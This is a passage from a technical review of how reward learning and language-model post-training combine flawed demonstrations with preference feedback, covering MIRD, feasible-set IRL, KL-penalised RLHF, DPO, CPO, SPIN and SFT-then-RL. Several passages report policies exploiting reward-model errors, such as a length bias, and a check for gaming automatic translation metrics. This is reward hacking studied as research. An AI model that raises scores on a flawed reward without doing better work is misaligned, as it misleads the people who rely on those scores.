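Adding sources reduces the random-error part of the bound, √(K/M), but leaves ω unchanged. Over 10,000 episodes, using 100 sources instead of one reduces that part from 100 to 10. But if all the sources are off by an average of five percentage points, ω is 500 and the extra annotators make no difference to the bound. A hundred people who watch the same truncated clips of the corridor are likely to err in the same direction.

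Ignoring these errors can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased has regret of about ω√K, or K if that is smaller. With K = 10,000, M = 100 and ω = 10, that is about 1,000, whereas the lower limit is about 10. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, and its regret grows roughly as √(K/M) + ω. The analysis assumes that one correct set of preferences exists, so it covers mistaken annotators but not annotators who legitimately want different things.

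The agent should give more weight to preferences when annotators have seen the full consequences of both options, particularly if the task is hard to demonstrate. It should rely more on demonstrations when the clips leave out important consequences and the demonstrator has shown that they can do the task. The delivery robot's developers can check both conditions by asking the teacher to attempt the fast route and by showing the teacher complete recordings.

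### Keeping both possibilities open

Sometimes the agent can't make such a check and has to act anyway. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider an agent with conflicting reward functions from two sources, at least one of which must be confidently wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods would again produce a compromise that explains neither source well.

Adding the two rewards isn't much better. In another of their examples, an assistant must book Alice one of four flights: $1 and 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. Alice asked for the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her previous bookings favoured cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The sum is −10 per dollar and −10 per hour, so the assistant books the $2, 5-hour flight. Neither source favoured this flight, but the assistant has no remaining uncertainty that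 would lead it to ask Alice.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a range of rewards rather than one:

1. Choose a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, of which a share b comes from an agent that follows one reward and the rest from an agent that follows the other.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would produce this mixture of behaviour.
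4. Repeat with new values of b to build up a distribution over rewards.

For the delivery robot, this produces a range of rewards, from those that strongly favour the slow route to those that strongly favour the fast one. Every reward in the distribution preserves the behaviour on which the two sources agree. For example, if both rewards lead the robot to close doors behind it, every reward in the distribution does too.

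MIRD also guarantees that an agent following any reward in the distribution will get a true expected return at least as high as the worse of the two returns it would get by following one of the original rewards. If the slow route is really worth 2.0 and the fast one 2.5, the robot's expected return will be at least 2.0. This guarantee is no stronger than that of picking one source at random, and it offers little protection if both sources are wrong.

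#### What the caution costs

The main benefit of keeping a range of rewards is that the agent can avoid irreversible steps until it knows more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' agent chooses the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\big].$$

Q(s, a) is the action's value for the task, Q_r is its value if r is the true reward, and ∅ means doing nothing. The second term penalizes making any of the possible rewards harder to achieve later, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

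They tested this in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into dough and then make the dough into cake or toast. It can also use the flour directly for pasta, but not once it has made dough. If one source wants cake and the other wants toast, the sensible action is to make dough and wait for more information. Similarly, the delivery robot would drive to where the routes split and ask there.

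In one test, one source rated cake at 3 and the other rated toast at 3, while both rated pasta at 1. With MIRD, the agent made dough, since neither source would have led it to make pasta. But both sources might be wrong about the dish they rated highest, in which case pasta would be best and the agent would have used up the flour.

A variant called MIRD-IF covers this possibility by also considering rewards that take some of their weights from one source and some from the other. With it, the agent saved the flour, which is safer but leaves Alice without anything to eat. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that every method has to trade safety against usefulness. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at preventing a strong reward from one source from outweighing a weak one from the other, but they occasionally led the agent to do nothing when it should have made dough.

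The method also takes a lot of computation, because each sample from the distribution requires a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm requires a model of how every action affects the environment. The published tests used only this kitchen and did not include an agent that asks questions, although the main reason to keep several possible rewards is that the agent can learn more later.

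### Bounding mistakes instead of modelling them

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid probabilities of mistakes altogether. For each demonstrator k, someone states an upper limit ε_k on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The algorithm keeps only rewards that respect every limit:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) - R(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

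where R(π) is the expected return of policy π. Kim and colleagues call these rewards the feasible set. Each new demonstrator can only shrink it, and the true reward stays inside as long as the stated limits are correct.

For the delivery robot, let d again be the fast route's reward minus the slow route's. The slow drives imply that d ≤ ε. Kim and colleagues allow further constraints when someone knows that one behaviour is better than another, so the teacher's comparisons could supply the constraint d > 0. If ε = 0.5, d must be above 0 and at most 0.5, so the robot takes the fast route without having to decide how much weight a comparison should get relative to a drive. If ε = 0, no value of d satisfies both constraints, which reveals the conflict. Fitting a combined likelihood would have hidden the conflict by producing a compromise value of d.

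Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set can closely match the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided the demonstrators together reveal enough about what is worse than what. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version the best demonstrator knew all the shortcuts, and in the other each demonstrator knew only one. The comparison method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumed β = 1 for every demonstrator. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so lower is better.

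| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One, knowing one shortcut (first version) | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Twenty, the best knowing all shortcuts | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One, knowing one shortcut (second version) | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, each knowing a different shortcut | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method barely improved with twenty demonstrators who each knew one shortcut. Nineteen of the twenty did not take a given shortcut, so the method treated that shortcut as undesirable. The feasible set preserved the useful information provided by the one demonstrator who took it.

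The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one of five calculation tools correctly. The model trained with feasible sets rated a perfect solution above a nearly perfect one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the model trained with maximum entropy. A model that rated everything equally would have scored 50%.

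In both experiments, the demonstrators had different gaps in knowledge, so one could make up for what another didn't know. Twenty teachers who all avoid the same narrow door would not correct each other. The method also depends on the stated limits. If the fast route is better by 1, the algorithm excludes the truth when ε is set to 0.5, and the slow drives constrain almost nothing when it is set to 10. When nobody knows the right limit, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose one and gradually tightening it while checking how well the resulting policy performs. But that check requires a measure of success that doesn't come from the demonstrations, and for the delivery robot that would again be the teacher's judgement of its runs.

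## How does the conflict appear in language model training?

Developers of language models usually train on demonstrations, which here are written answers, before they train on preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this sequence to train models that summarise posts from the website Reddit:

1. They took a model that had already learned to predict text and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with human-written summaries.
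2. Labellers compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.
4. They trained the SFT model further with reinforcement learning to increase its reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original SFT model.

In the last step, an answer y to a prompt x earns

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

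where r is the reward model's score and α the weight of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers varied, and it keeps them similar to the summaries the reward model learned from. But it also ties the final model to the people who wrote the answers, whether or not they wrote them well.

### What the penalty preserves

The best policy under this objective has a simple formula, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives. For a single prompt, training maximises

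$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\Big].$$

Since r(y) equals α log exp(r(y)/α), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\alpha \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\alpha)}.$$

The denominator would be a policy if it summed to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\alpha), \qquad J(\pi) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*).$$

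The first term of J doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* is the best policy. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its SFT probability times exp(r/α). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the SFT model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

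Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. People prefer the first, and its reward is higher by 1, but it is rare in the demonstrations, so the SFT model gives it a probability of 1%. The odds on the preferred answer start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(1/α).

| α | Factor exp(1/α) | Final probability of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
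| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

At α = 0.5, the model still gives the worse answer 93% of the time, even though the reward model ranks the two answers correctly and training has succeeded completely. The preferred answer becomes more likely than the other only when α is below about 0.22. In general, its reward must exceed the other answer's by more than α times the logarithm of the ratio between their SFT probabilities. The penalty works somewhat like the permanent imitation loss in game agents, which also preserved mistakes when correcting them would have gained too little reward.

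The required lead can be large for long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose a better answer has 100 words, and the SFT model gives each one half the probability of the corresponding word in its usual answer. The usual answer is then 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 69. Even at α = 0.05, the better answer needs a lead of about 3.5 to match the usual one.

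Lowering α doesn't correct flaws that the preference feedback doesn't penalize. If two answers have the same reward, the factor exp(r/α) is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays exactly as it was in the SFT model. If 80% of the written answers open with a needless apology and the reward model scores answers the same with or without one, about 80% of the final model's answers will also open with one.

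A low α also exposes the model to the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different penalty weights to optimise an early version of their reward model, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. The summaries improved at first as the policy moved away from the SFT model, but got worse as it moved further, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' judgements.

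One error in a later reward model was a bias towards longer summaries. Labellers made small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Choosing α therefore involves a trade-off between the demonstrators' mistakes and the reward model's.

### When judges rank the demonstrations below the model's answers

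This matters because the written answers in the Reddit data were not as good as the best the model could produce. The people who wrote the posts also wrote the summaries, and the researchers filtered these for quality and length. Labellers then compared them with the output of several models.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on both demonstrations and preference feedback beat the human summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained on demonstrations alone through supervised fine-tuning, won only 43% of the time, slightly short of matching the human summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on both signals won about 65% of the time after a correction for length, which had accounted for around five percentage points of its lead. Labellers gave its summaries a perfect score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries.

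The labellers' judgements seem trustworthy by the researchers' standard, since the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

Part of the result may reflect a difference in aims between the researchers and the people who wrote the posts. The researchers judged a summary by how well it informs someone who can't see the post. Someone who summarizes their own post may expect people to read both, and so has less reason to cover everything. The model trained on preferences improved most over the SFT model in coverage.

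The experiment doesn't show that preferences are more useful than good demonstrations, because Stiennon and colleagues could not put the same effort into collecting carefully written summaries. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time.

In a second dataset, of news articles, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary. They also preferred summaries from an SFT model trained on the human-written summaries to those summaries themselves. The model was set to generate mostly its most probable words, which may filter out errors that only some of the writers made.

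Human-written answers don't always lose to a model's. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the best model only tied with human summaries, winning 51% of comparisons with a margin of error of 5 points. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on demonstrations and preferences, won 35% of its comparisons with human summaries.

#### Translation

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked the same question about translations. They used FLORES-200, a professional-quality dataset that had also helped train their translation model, ALMA. They had ALMA and GPT-4 translate 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and five other languages. They then scored the model and human translations with two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, which compare a translation with the original sentence rather than with a human version. The table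 shows how often each metric scored the model's translation above the human one.

| Translations | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA, into English | 73.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4, into English | 79.4% | 54.3% |
| ALMA, out of English | 42.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4, out of English | 49.1% | 38.1% |

The human translations scored lower than the machine translations in one direction and higher in the other. These metrics correlate well with human judgement, but they are learned models that make errors, and human raters did not compare the human translations with the machine ones. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the human translator left an abbreviation for Haiti's electoral council unexplained, while both models spelled it out.

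Xu and colleagues then built preference pairs in which a human translation had no special status. For each sentence they scored the human, ALMA and GPT-4 versions, and took the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They trained ALMA on these pairs with a loss that can be written, in the notation used here, as

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi(y_w) - \alpha \log \pi(y_l)\big) - \log \pi(y_w),$$

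where y_w is the preferred translation and y_l the rejected one. DPO uses only the first term, and divides each probability by that of the starting model. Xu and colleagues leave out that division, which removes the explicit pull towards a model trained on flawed references. Their second term is an imitation loss, but it imitates whichever translation won.

For translations out of English, ALMA's average KIWI-XXL score rose from 82.7 to 85.7, above the human translations' 83.5. Fine-tuning on the preferred translations alone gave 82.4, and DPO gave 82.1. The missing division probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because adding the imitation term to DPO also improved its results significantly.

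The metrics used to choose the training pairs were also used to score the result, so the model might have learned to score well on them without translating better. To check, Xu and colleagues chose the pairs with only one metric, and scores on the other metric rose too. They also asked four bilingual speakers to rate 400 translations from Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. The new model averaged 5.16 and the old one 4.86.

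### Treating demonstrations as always better

Other methods assume the opposite, that a demonstration beats anything the model writes. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applies this assumption repeatedly. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an SFT model and repeat two steps:

1. The current model, π_t, writes its own answer y′ to each prompt in the demonstration data.
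2. The algorithm trains a new model to prefer the demonstration, y_D, to y′.

The loss in the second step has the same form as DPO's:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_D)}{\pi_t(y_D)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\Big)$$

This needs no new human judgements, since every demonstration counts as the preferred answer. If p_D(y) is the share of demonstrations that give answer y, and the model can represent the best solution, one round changes the probabilities to

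$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p_D(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if the model gives it less often than the demonstrators did, and less likely if the model gives it more often. Chen and colleagues prove that training stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. They acknowledge that this limits how well the model can perform.

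If the model already performs better than the demonstrations, SPIN makes it worse. Suppose 1% of the demonstrations give the better of two answers, and preference training has raised the model's probability of giving that answer to 50%. With α = 2, one round of SPIN lowers this probability to 9%, a second to 3% and a third to under 2%. LEOPARD's reward model had the same problem when it ranked slow demonstrations above the behavior of an agent that had found the fast route.

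In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model was probably far below the ceiling. It had seven billion parameters and was trained on 50,000 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by OpenAI's models, so the demonstrators were stronger than the learner. Four rounds of SPIN raised its average on six standard tests from 58.1 to 63.2, with smaller gains each time. More SFT on the same data added less than one point. After the second round, the SPIN model scored higher than a version of the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs.

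SFT and SPIN both aim to match the demonstrations, but SPIN can improve on SFT because a model trained on finite data doesn't fully match them, and SPIN trains it on the remaining differences. In one example, the demonstration said that current figures for how people commute in Southampton weren't available, but the SFT model invented precise percentages. After one round of SPIN, the model described the city's transport without giving any figures.

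#### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

SPIN has no separate reward model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning one makes better use of the same data. Its method drops AIHF's preference term and keeps the demonstration term, which is used to find the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely. As in AIHF, training alternates between the policy and the reward. The reward model learns to score each demonstration above the policy's own answer.

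Training with a reward flexible enough to represent any preference would reproduce the distribution of the demonstrations, which is also the target of SFT and SPIN. Any advantage over these methods must therefore come from how the reward model generalises to new prompts, or from training on the language model's own answers.

Zeng and colleagues first tested the method on the Reddit task. A model with 6.9 billion parameters wrote 10,000 summaries as demonstrations, and a model with one billion learned from them. An automated judge preferred the smaller model's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after the new method. But the larger model had learned from human preferences, and its summaries reflected them, so the smaller model needed no preference labels. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary human writing would work as well.

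On UltraChat, the new method raised the average on the six tests from 60.0% to 62.8%, while SPIN reached 59.8% after two rounds. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the new method reached 6.60. SPIN's score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round, then fell to 3.29 in the second. Chen and colleagues saw steady gains from SPIN over four rounds with a different starting model, so its stability seems to depend on the set-up.

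Zeng and colleagues also tested whether their reward model agreed with known preferences between answers. Its average accuracy was 69.8%, up from 55.9% for the starting model, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the level of random guessing. The demonstrations may contain too few refusals of harmful requests for the reward model to learn when a refusal is the better answer. A few explicit preferences could supply that information.

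### Training in stages or all at once

Developers usually train a language model on demonstrations first and then on preferences, so the second stage can undo what the model learned in the first. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that training in sequence generally gives a worse trade-off between the two objectives than training on both together. It proposes two joint methods, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, that require almost no extra computation.

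Suppose a model has a single adjustable number. The SFT loss is lowest when the number is 0, the preference loss is lowest when it is 1, and both losses grow at the same rate as the number moves away from those values. If the model is trained on one loss and then the other, and the second stage runs long enough, the number ends at the value that minimizes the second loss, and the effect of the first stage is lost. Training on the sum of the two losses brings the number to 0.5.

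Whether 0.5 is an improvement depends on why the two losses disagree. Forgetting the demonstrations makes the model worse if they teach something the comparisons never tested, such as how to format a table. But if the demonstrations are worse than what people prefer, the second stage is meant to make the model forget them. A proof about the trade-off can't show which case applies, because it treats both objectives as worth keeping.

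The paper's illustration also reverses the usual order by training on preferences before SFT, and it shows the preference loss rising again during SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both hold the new model near the SFT model by comparing the two throughout training, but SFT has no term that holds the model near its starting point. The usual order would therefore probably cause less forgetting.

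Some evidence from preference training in successive stages supports this. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train models for harmlessness and then helpfulness, or in the reverse order, and measured the margin by which a model favoured the better answer in each pair.

| Order of training | Margin on the first aim, before and after the second stage | Final accuracy on the first aim |
|---|---|---|
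| Harmless, then helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | 61.4% |
| Helpful, then harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | 55.4% |

In both orders, the second stage weakened the aim trained in the first, but accuracy stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. Neither stage used demonstrations, so these results only suggest how much a preference stage might erase of what a model learned in SFT.

Joint training did better in Li and colleagues' tests of AIHF, where the demonstrations were good. Xu and colleagues also trained a translation model on imitation and comparison at once, but they avoided the conflict by having it imitate only translations that were preferred in the comparisons. Neither result shows that joint training helps when the demonstrations are the weaker signal.

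### Expert solutions in reinforcement learning for reasoning

For mathematics problems, developers can often replace human preferences, and the reward model learned from them, with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Experiments with this check show what happens to flawed demonstrations when the reward is almost always right, so they are easier cases than experiments with preferences.

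A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the algorithm calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every solution is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

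*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) addresses this with LUFFY, which adds solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to the group. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced it with one expert solution and seven of the model's own for each problem. If the expert succeeds and all seven fail, the average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The expert's solution then has an advantage of 2.65, and each failed attempt has −0.38. If six of the seven succeed, the expert's solution has an advantage of only 0.38, the same as each correct attempt. If all seven succeed, the expert's solution has no influence.

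The pull towards the demonstrations therefore fades separately for each problem as the model learns to solve it. The Q-filter used in robotics had a similar aim but relied on a critic's estimates, whereas LUFFY uses actual results. LUFFY also gives more weight to words in the expert's solution that have a low probability under the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this keeps the model's solutions from becoming too uniform.

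#### A faulty comparison

LUFFY and several related methods reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these comparisons used a weakened baseline. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, made SFT discard most of the data in each update when it ran in a memory-saving mode. A second bug gave too much weight to words in short answers. Fixing both raised the SFT model's average on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on other software, so the DeepSpeed bug, the larger of the two, affected only the baseline.

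Limozin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and compared the result with the mixed methods. SRFT adds the SFT and reinforcement learning losses in every batch. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution to continue. HPT switches between SFT and reinforcement learning based on how often the model succeeds.

| Training | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge |
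|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |

The corrected sequence scores highest in mathematics, and SRFT scores highest in the other subjects. The scores for the mixed methods are the published ones. When Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY, it scored lower, at 46.3 in mathematics.

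The gap was much wider with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that had seen little mathematics. SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method. After SFT, the model already earned about 60% of the available reward at the first step of reinforcement learning, while the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly.

These results support training in stages when the demonstrations are good. The dataset contained only solutions that had passed the automatic check, so no demonstration led to a wrong answer. The experiments therefore give little evidence about how a mixed method would perform with a poor expert.

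### Does a better SFT model lead to a better final model?

If reinforcement learning can correct the demonstrators' mistakes, the quality of the SFT model may matter less than its test scores suggest. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) examined this for mathematical reasoning, again with an automatic check as the reward, and found that a higher score after SFT often did not predict a higher score after reinforcement learning. This was partly because training on simple or repeated examples inflated the SFT score.

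The SFT model's loss on unseen reasoning examples and its pass@k for a large k both predicted the outcome better. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64, and reinforcement learning can then make that solution more common. As in the two-answer example, this depends on the SFT model giving the right answer some probability.

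In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately corrupted the demonstrations. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They sorted the model's own mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operator or skipping a step. A program then inserted one type of mistake into the first or last calculation of a solution and changed the later steps to match. In some versions, it corrupted only the reasoning or only the final answer. Across these variations, they corrupted 10% to 100% of the solutions, which gave 361 training sets, including the original.

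The researchers fine-tuned a model on each set and then applied GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

| Demonstrations | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| None | – | 35.0% |

Even the worst corrupted set led to a final accuracy only 1.8 points below that of the correct set. Across all the training sets, the correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO was close to zero, partly because the final scores hardly varied.

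A second test used short demonstrations, each showing a single addition in the required format. Training on eight examples with wrong sums led to a final accuracy of 69.3%, well above the result with thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of an answer, and that the model then finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning. They suggest that long training on full solutions narrows what the model later explores, much as a cloned policy can keep a robot on a poor path. However, eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%. There is no obvious reason why wrong sums would teach the format better, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

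Limozin and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, since fixing SFT improved the final model, but the tasks differ. A small model can work out school arithmetic on its own once it knows the format, whereas Llama needed the expert solutions to make progress on competition problems. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that SFT teaches reasoning and evidence that it teaches only the form of reasoning. It also cites a finding that models from early in SFT make better starting points than those with the highest scores.

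The recovery from corrupted demonstrations also depended on a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. At that weight, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer with a reward of 1 over a wrong one by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. GRPO rescales rewards, so the formula is only a rough guide, but a factor of that size would overwhelm almost any bias left by SFT. Such a weak penalty works when a program checks the answers, because the model has little to exploit. When Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model fitted to preferences, their summaries got worse once the policy moved too far from the SFT model. With reward models of this kind, developers therefore need a stronger penalty, which also preserves more of the demonstrators' mistakes.
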